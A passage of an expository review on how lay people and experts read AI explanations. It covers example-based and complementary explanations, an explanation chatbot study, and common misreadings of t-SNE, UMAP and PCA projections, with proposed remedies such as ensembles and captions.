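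| A second, complementary explanation | Overgeneralisation | Little correction in nine interviews |
| Correction in conversation | Overgeneralisation | Large gains among 316 people, but not with examples |

A display could also show *rival cases*, which ordinary neighbours leave out. For the query at 6.4, it could add the nearest case from class B, at 6.5. This case is much closer than any of the three As, which gives the viewer a good reason to doubt the model's answer. The leaf experiment by Yang and colleagues supports adding rival cases, although it also gave participants immediate feedback. In QuickDraw, rival drawings did not always improve people's opinion of the system.

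Ford and Keane mention a more elaborate proposal by Herchenbach and colleagues that combines prototypes, near misses from other classes and near hits from the same class. They warn that it is not based on user studies and that handling so many kinds of example at once may be a problem.

*Domain information* gives viewers some of the knowledge they lack. Ford and Keane describe an experiment by Dikmen and Burns in which non-experts made investments with the help of an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. People who were also told why a factor mattered made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the assistant's advice. They also trusted the assistant less, which seems reasonable since it made mistakes. For Kannada numerals, the equivalent might be a chart showing acceptable variants of each numeral and the features that distinguish similar numerals.

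### Choosing examples for a particular viewer

*Bayesian teaching* treats the viewer as someone who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, and chooses the examples that should bring those beliefs closest to what the model does. Suppose a viewer knows that a model puts red balls in class A, and thinks it equally likely that the model sorts by colour or by shape. In fact it sorts by shape. Another red ball in class A would fit both ideas and teach the viewer nothing. A green ball in class A is more informative. If the viewer thinks this result has a 90% chance under sorting by shape and a 10% chance under sorting by colour, the probability of shape rises from 0.5 to

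(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Bayesian teaching would therefore select the green ball.

Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *I-CEE*, objected that this method assumes the same viewer for everyone. A person who already sorts by shape needs different examples from one who sorts by colour. Their method, I-CEE, estimates what each person knows:

1. A program finds *concepts*, which are directions in the network's representation that are enough to reproduce its predictions.
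2. The viewer labels some images. The program then gives each concept a weight between 0 and 1, chosen so that a copy of the network with these weights gives the same labels as the viewer. This copy is the simulated viewer.
3. For each training image, the program calculates the simulated viewer's confidence in the network's label, with and without a heat map of the important pixels.
4. It selects the images for which the heat map lowers this confidence most. An image that goes from 0.7 to 0.2 scores 0.5, and ranks above one that goes from 0.9 to 0.8.

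The last step draws on the *hypercorrection effect*, a finding from educational psychology that people learn most from correcting errors they were confident about.

Rong and colleagues tested I-CEE against Bayesian teaching with 100 people, 50 for each method. Participants saw 20 examples with heat maps and then predicted the network's labels for 15 new images. On road signs, I-CEE improved their accuracy by 11.5% (p = 0.007). On birds, the methods did not differ significantly overall. For the six birds that the network misclassified, people predicted its answer 46.3% of the time with I-CEE and 40.3% with Bayesian teaching, but Rong and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison.

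In the experiment, all participants first studied two of the four classes so that they would think like a preset simulated viewer. I-CEE tailored the examples to that viewer rather than to the participants' own knowledge. The experiment also had no group without examples, so the result doesn't show how much either method helps.

The task was forward simulation, or predicting the model's output, which differs from finding its errors. Someone may learn that the network will label a bird a crested auklet and still not know that the bird is a least auklet. People who don't know the domain need a source of the right answer in addition to examples that teach them the model's behaviour.

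### Adding a second explanation

Overgeneralisation needs a different remedy, because the viewer draws a conclusion about the model that the explanation doesn't support. Xuan and colleagues proposed pairing each explanation with a *complementary explanation*, which gives people the information they would otherwise be likely to make up. For the heart patient, a counterfactual shows what to change, and feature scores show that cholesterol still contributed most to the prediction.

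Their framework measures how much a second explanation Y adds to a first explanation X:

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

Here H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y, and I(X; Y) is the amount it shares with X. If Y conveys five facts and X already conveys two of them, the gain is three. People need some overlap to connect the two explanations, so the goal is not the largest possible gain. H depends on the number of features and the form and length of the explanation, so designers have to decide how to measure it before they can calculate the gain.

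The framework came without a user study, and later interviews by Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi suggest that adding a second explanation isn't enough. The nine participants saw three explanations one at a time, then together on a dashboard. These were the counterfactual, feature scores and *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curves, which show how the model's score for one applicant changes as a single feature varies. Together, the three explanations contained the information needed to answer every question the interviewers asked.

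Participants often kept their earlier misreadings anyway. One wrongly inferred feature importance from the ICE curves and, when the feature scores seemed to match, took this as confirmation that the curves could be read that way. Another couldn't make sense of the feature scores and ignored them. A chatbot that answered questions by showing the appropriate explanation did not reliably correct the misreadings either, because it never told people why the first explanation couldn't answer their question.

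### Correcting the misreading in conversation

The *Explanation Navigator* is a chatbot that addresses this gap. When a user asks a question, it works in four steps:

1. It identifies what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the question, using a prepared description of that explanation's purpose, method and limits.
3. If the explanation cannot, the chatbot tells the user why.
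4. It then shows another explanation that can.

A language model interprets the question and words the reply, while separate programs compute the explanations. This should reduce the risk that the chatbot shows made-up numbers.

Xuan and colleagues tested the chatbot online with 316 people, who saw either feature scores or ICE curves. For each type of explanation, one group saw only the explanation, a second used a version of the chatbot that stopped after step 3, and a third used the full version. The chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without using the chatbot. For six of these questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people gave that answer.

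| | Feature scores | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The full version also raised accuracy on the questions that the explanation did answer, from 67.6% to 80.4% for feature scores. People had therefore learnt to distinguish the two kinds of question, and had not improved their scores on the other questions just by answering "cannot tell" to everything. Pointing out a limit helped, and showing where to find the answer helped considerably more. Users of the two chatbots spent similar amounts of time on the study, which makes the comparison between them fairer. The comparison with the first group is less reliable, because its members took about 10 minutes in total and the chatbot users about 16.

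The online study did not include neighbours, prototypes or counterfactuals. To use the Explanation Navigator with neighbours, a developer would have to describe their limits in its knowledge base. If someone asked which part of the 6 had caused the network's mistake, the chatbot could explain that the three zeros don't show this and offer a saliency map. A person who can't read the numeral is more likely to ask whether it really is a zero. The chatbot could warn that the neighbours don't settle this, but neither would another explanation of the network. The person would need information about the numerals themselves, or help from someone who can read them.

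## How people read projections

In a row of similar cases, viewers can look at the cases themselves, but a projection shows each case only as a dot, so most of the information is in the spacing. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues recommended visualisation for newcomers to modelling, but newcomers have to interpret the spacing, and the most familiar guides for doing so are road maps and ordinary charts.

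### Habits from maps and charts

Three assumptions work well on those:

- *Closeness means similarity.* A road map has a single scale, so two towns that are twice as far apart on paper are about twice as far apart on the ground.
- *Gaps separate categories.* If a map shows water all around a piece of land, it is an island.
- *Axes mean something.* On a chart of weight against height, a dot further to the right stands for a taller person.

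On a t-SNE or UMAP map, the first assumption holds only roughly, and only for nearby dots. The second is unreliable because wide gaps can come from tiny differences. The third fails completely for t-SNE, whose formula uses only the distances between dots, so a map turned upside down fits the data equally well. PCA's axes have meaning, but each mixes many of the numbers in the representation.

People probably bring these habits to projections, although the experiments below did not test why participants read the projections as they did. *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mistake with charts of feature scores. Some people read a feature's value from a dot's position along the axis, when the chart shows that value by colour.

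### Novices and experts choose the most useful plot

Papers that introduce a projection method often print its maps beside those of rival methods and leave readers to judge which is best. *A Behavioral Investigation of Dimensionality Reduction* (Lewis, van der Maaten and de Sa, 2012) tested whether people agree in these judgments. The participants were 31 undergraduates who knew nothing about dimensionality reduction and five experts (three graduate students and two faculty members). The experts and 15 of the undergraduates received descriptions and pictures of the data, while the other 16 undergraduates received no information about it.

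In the first experiment, each trial showed nine maps of one dataset, each made with a different method, including PCA and t-SNE. Participants chose the two most useful maps and the least useful one. The second experiment used nine settings of t-SNE that made the clusters more or less distinct. Both experiments used seven datasets.

Lewis and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

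where A is the share of pairs of people who gave a map the same rating, and C is the share expected by chance. Each trial produced two positive ratings, one negative and six neutral, so C is (2/9)² + (1/9)² + (6/9)² ≈ 0.51. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

| Group | Nine methods | Nine t-SNE settings |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Novices without information | −0.28 | −0.32 |
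| Novices with information | −0.40 | −0.26 |

A kappa of 0.39 means that two experts gave a map the same rating about 70% of the time, compared with 51% by chance. The usual formula can't produce the kappa values reported for the novices. With n people, kappa can't fall below −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.07 for 15 or 16 people, because so many people choosing among three ratings can't all disagree with one another. The calculation must have differed from the standard one or contained an error. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the novices disagreed more than people rating at random, but it is safer to conclude only that the novices showed no sign of agreeing.

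In their ratings, novices who knew about the data concentrated on fewer maps but were split over whether those maps were useful or useless. They preferred maps that filled the available space (a correlation of 0.44), which mattered much less to the experts (0.17). But knowing about the data sometimes helped. Novices who knew that the Swiss roll dataset was continuous gave a much lower rating to a t-SNE map that split it into clusters than novices who didn't.

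In the first experiment, the experts' positive ratings also rose with trustworthiness, the measure that penalises false neighbours (a correlation of 0.41). No group of novices showed this pattern. In the second experiment, the experts preferred clustered maps for some datasets and continuous ones for others, whereas novices mostly rejected the more clustered maps whatever the data. But the experts' ratings no longer correlated strongly with trustworthiness, so their agreement doesn't prove that they were right. The five experts came from one institution and may have learnt the same conventions.

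The instructions deliberately left "useful" undefined, which may explain some of the disagreement. Participants also never had to answer a question about the data, so a novice who called a map useful might have read it correctly or might have mistaken a wide gap for a large difference.

### Judging similarity from a map of a classifier

Vanbrabant and colleagues did ask 16 computer scientists such questions in a study of their interactive system. Each participant used both that system and a static t-SNE map of a classifier's output layer, with handwritten digits in one and pictures of clothing in the other.

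In one task, participants ranked three pairs of classes from most to least similar. They earned 0.25 points for each correct comparison between two pairs, and another 0.25 if the whole ranking was correct. The six possible rankings score 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so random guessing would give a median of 0.375. The participants' median was 0.75 for clothing and 0.375 for digits, the same as guessing. There was no significant difference between the two displays.

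A typical participant ranked the digits no better than guessing, despite having a background in computing. Vanbrabant and colleagues attribute the better result for clothing to its more distinctive classes. If they are right, participants may have relied on how shoes and shirts look rather than on the spacing of the dots.

A clear map can also make people more confident. In another task, participants drew the boundary between two classes and explained its position. The eight who used the static map second were more confident with it than they had been with the interactive system (median 5 versus 4 on a five-point scale). Vanbrabant and colleagues think this was because t-SNE produces cleaner clusters. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays.

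Neither study tested lay readers on maps of an AI model. Lewis and colleagues tested novices on maps of datasets, and the other study tested computer scientists on maps of a classifier. Direct tests of lay readers appear to be rare, and much of the other evidence comes from professionals. For example, Sedlmair, Brehmer and colleagues interviewed 24 data analysts from different fields for *Dimensionality Reduction in the Wild* (2012). Research on analysts can reveal mistakes that people still make after training, but it can't show how someone who has never heard of t-SNE reads a map.

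### Seventy-one research papers

Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, examined how scientists outside computer science read projections in print. They selected papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business in four steps:

1. A database search for the preceding five years returned 52,141 papers.
2. They kept the 21,083 with more than five citations and sampled 500 from each field.
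3. They could easily obtain 930 of these 2,000 papers, of which 347 contained a picture of a projection.
4. Four of the researchers each picked five papers per field at random, 80 in all, and they later excluded nine that the database had assigned to the wrong field.

For each of the remaining 71 papers, they recorded the data, the projection method, and the plot's design and role in the analysis. They also recorded the claims in the text and captions that were based on the plot. A paper can count towards several rows of the table.

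| What the paper interpreted | Papers |
|---|---|
| Several clusters in comparison | 46 |
| Regions, axes or quadrants | 34 |
| The relationship to another variable, often shown by colour | 29 |
| One cluster | 23 |
| A single point | 9 |
| Several individual points | 8 |
| Outliers | 5 |

The most common reading was therefore a comparison between clusters, which t-SNE and UMAP support poorly. But not all of these 46 papers were mistaken, because most papers in the sample used PCA. One of the 46, a study of biofuels, concluded from a PCA plot that clusters for different types of fuel were further apart than clusters for different burning temperatures. That comparison could be wrong only if the clusters that look close are far apart in a direction the plot leaves out.

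Cashman and colleagues also identified several kinds of inappropriate use:

- *Distances between clusters.* Papers commonly interpreted these on maps made with methods that don't preserve them.
- *Axes.* Some plots had grid lines or axes labelled "UMAP1" and "UMAP2", and one paper defined four clusters by the four quadrants of its plot.
- *Outlines.* Several papers marked clusters with ellipses or rectangles, although the cases inside such a shape may not belong together in the original data.
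- *Statistical tests.* Some papers ran tests on the projected positions instead of on the original data.
- *Choice of method.* Many papers used PCA to find clusters, a task for which t-SNE and UMAP did better in earlier research.

However, a gap on a PCA plot is better evidence of separate groups than the same gap on a UMAP map.

The audit gives counts for the readings in the table but not for the mistakes, which it describes only as common or widespread. It therefore shows that trained researchers misread global distances in published work, but not how often they do so. The 71 papers are also a small sample, as Cashman and colleagues acknowledge.

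The papers most often used a projection to confirm something the researchers already expected. In one, researchers measured honeys with an electronic tongue, a set of sensors for liquids, and took separate clusters on a PCA plot as evidence that the device could distinguish honeys by the flowers they came from. Cashman and colleagues suggest training a classifier for this purpose, because it can use all the information in the measurements. The same advice applies to a map of a neural network. Someone who wants to know whether the network can distinguish sixes from zeros can check how often it confuses them.

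*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (2025) attributes this misuse mainly to practitioners' limited knowledge of the methods, and finds that earlier attempts to correct it have not worked. It discusses letting software choose the projection. That might prevent a poor choice, but a reader could still misinterpret the gaps in a well-chosen projection.

### A map of genomes coloured by race

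Misreadings matter more when a figure reaches the public. In 2024, a paper from All of Us, an American research programme that aims to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers, included a UMAP plot of participants' genomes. The colours showed participants' self-reported race, and the plot appeared to contain clearly defined racial clusters.

*Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (Nylund, Correll and Padilla, 2026) summarises the criticism that followed. Critics said that the figure falsely implied that biology determines race, and that it oversimplified both genetic ancestry and the way societies construct racial categories. Nylund and colleagues call the seemingly well-defined clusters an artefact of UMAP and note that the figure did not show how uncertain the positions were.

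The sharp edges and wide gaps can fairly be called artefacts, because UMAP can produce them from data with much less separation. But the word is too strong if it means that the groups have no basis in the data. UMAP normally positions dots without using their colours, so a match between colours and clusters suggests that reported race has some statistical relationship with the genetic measurements. The plot can't show how large the differences between groups are, or whether they are large compared with the differences within each group. Measuring that requires calculations on the genomes.

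The critics predicted that readers would conclude the groups were biologically separate. This is plausible, since even scientists read distances between clusters this way, but only an experiment could show how many readers drew that conclusion.

### Maps that change between runs, and maps that don't

t-SNE and UMAP both involve chance, so two runs on the same data can produce different maps. A published figure normally shows only one. Nylund and colleagues therefore propose making an *ensemble*, a collection of maps from many runs, and showing viewers which parts stay the same.

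One study ran UMAP with default settings on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each. To compare two maps, a program shifts, rotates and resizes one to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining difference, called the *Procrustes distance*. The size of this difference varied greatly between datasets. For one dataset made of circles in three dimensions, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run, so two analysts with identical data and settings could have counted different numbers of clusters.

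A map that stays the same across repeated runs can still be misleading. Nylund and colleagues also used points from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution, a round cloud without any clusters. The median of 1,000 maps was almost identical to a single map, and both showed dense and sparse areas that did not exist in the distribution. Any random sample contains a few chance clumps, and every run started from the same sample. An analyst who repeated the run as a check would have become more confident in a false pattern.

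To expose such patterns, the researchers changed the data slightly before each run, either by adding random noise or leaving out some points. They then aligned the maps and took each dot's median position. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the false structure without greatly affecting the usual quality scores. With more noise, the combined maps generally showed the overall layout better but were worse at keeping neighbouring points close together.

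The median can hide uncertainty too. Suppose a dot lands in the left cluster in 60 of 100 runs and in the right cluster in the other 40. Its median position is in the left cluster, so the viewer can't tell that it often lands in the right one. Nylund and colleagues tried five displays, one of which therefore colours each dot by how much it moves between runs. Another draws an ellipse around each dot's range of positions, and a third shows several maps side by side. The fourth shows the density of dots over all the runs, and the fifth shows the paths that dots take from one run to the next.

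They did not test any of these displays on people. A lay viewer might understand that a large ellipse means a dot's position is uncertain, or might mistake it for the size of a group. If nobody changed the data between runs, small ellipses could even make viewers more confident in a pattern that is stable but false.

### Letting viewers probe the model

There is some evidence that interactive views help people, though it comes from the same 16 computer scientists. In another of Vanbrabant and colleagues' tasks, participants described how an image would have to change for the classifier to assign it to a different class. They scored 63% with the static map and 90% with the interactive system, which let them morph one image into another and see the prediction change. The difference was statistically significant, but the experimenters caution that 16 people were too few to detect an effect of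 this size reliably.

The interactive system also misled some participants. They ranked three regions of the map by how much they would trust the classifier there: one with a single clear class, one with overlapping classes, and one with no data. Nine of the 16 ranked the empty region higher when they used the interactive system, and four of these moved it above the region with the single clear class. The main cause seems to have been a grid that filled the empty region with generated images and confident predictions. Participants saw a different dataset with each display, so some of the change may have come from the data.

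Vanbrabant and colleagues advise designers to mark generated images clearly and to show how far each one is from the nearest real case. They have not tested these changes and do not recommend the current system for non-technical users.

### Checking a reading against the original distances

A simpler interactive remedy is to show distances measured in the representation when a viewer asks for them. The Embedding Projector already lists a dot's nearest neighbours this way. Cashman and colleagues mention more elaborate tools, including a brush that corrects for distortion as the user selects a group. But none of the 71 papers they read used the kind of interactive analysis that visualisation researchers often build, so such tools may not reach many readers.

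Even when the right distances are available, viewers need a reason to look at them. Nuthalapati and colleagues built a system that prompts users to check their interpretations, although it works with charts of feature scores rather than projections. Users write down what they think the chart shows, a language model rewords this as a checkable statement, and the system highlights the relevant part of the chart or draws a better one. In one example, a user believed that blood pressure raised the predicted progression of diabetes for most patients, and a new chart showed that this was wrong.

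The researchers tested the system with 25 online participants, who most often gave their machine-learning experience the lowest rating. When participants missed a false statement using the original chart, they spotted it 56% of the time after seeing the improved charts. The study was preliminary and had no comparison group that looked at the original chart again.

A similar system for projections could respond to a statement such as "the network treats 4 and 9 as more alike than 4 and 0" by calculating the average distances between those digits in the representation. The viewer would get an answer without learning how t-SNE works.

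### Captions that warn against misreadings

A printed figure can't calculate distances on request, but it can have a caption. Lewis and colleagues recommended that authors explain how positions on the map relate to the original data. For a t-SNE map of the digit network, a caption might read:

"Each dot is one image. Dots close together are usually images the network represents as similar. The widths of gaps, the sizes of groups and the directions up, down, left and right have no reliable meaning."

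Removing the axis labels and grid lines would support the last sentence. For the genome plot, the caption could also give the average genetic distance within and between groups, so that readers could compare the gaps in the plot with these averages.

Neither Lewis and colleagues nor Cashman and colleagues tested captions. The nearest evidence is Xuan and colleagues' chatbot experiment, in which explaining the limits of a feature-score chart or an ICE curve made people much more likely to recognise questions they couldn't answer from it. But the chatbot responded to people's own questions, while a caption is easy to skip. An experiment could show lay people the digit map with or without the caption and ask which two digits the network represents as most alike, with "cannot tell from this map" as an option.
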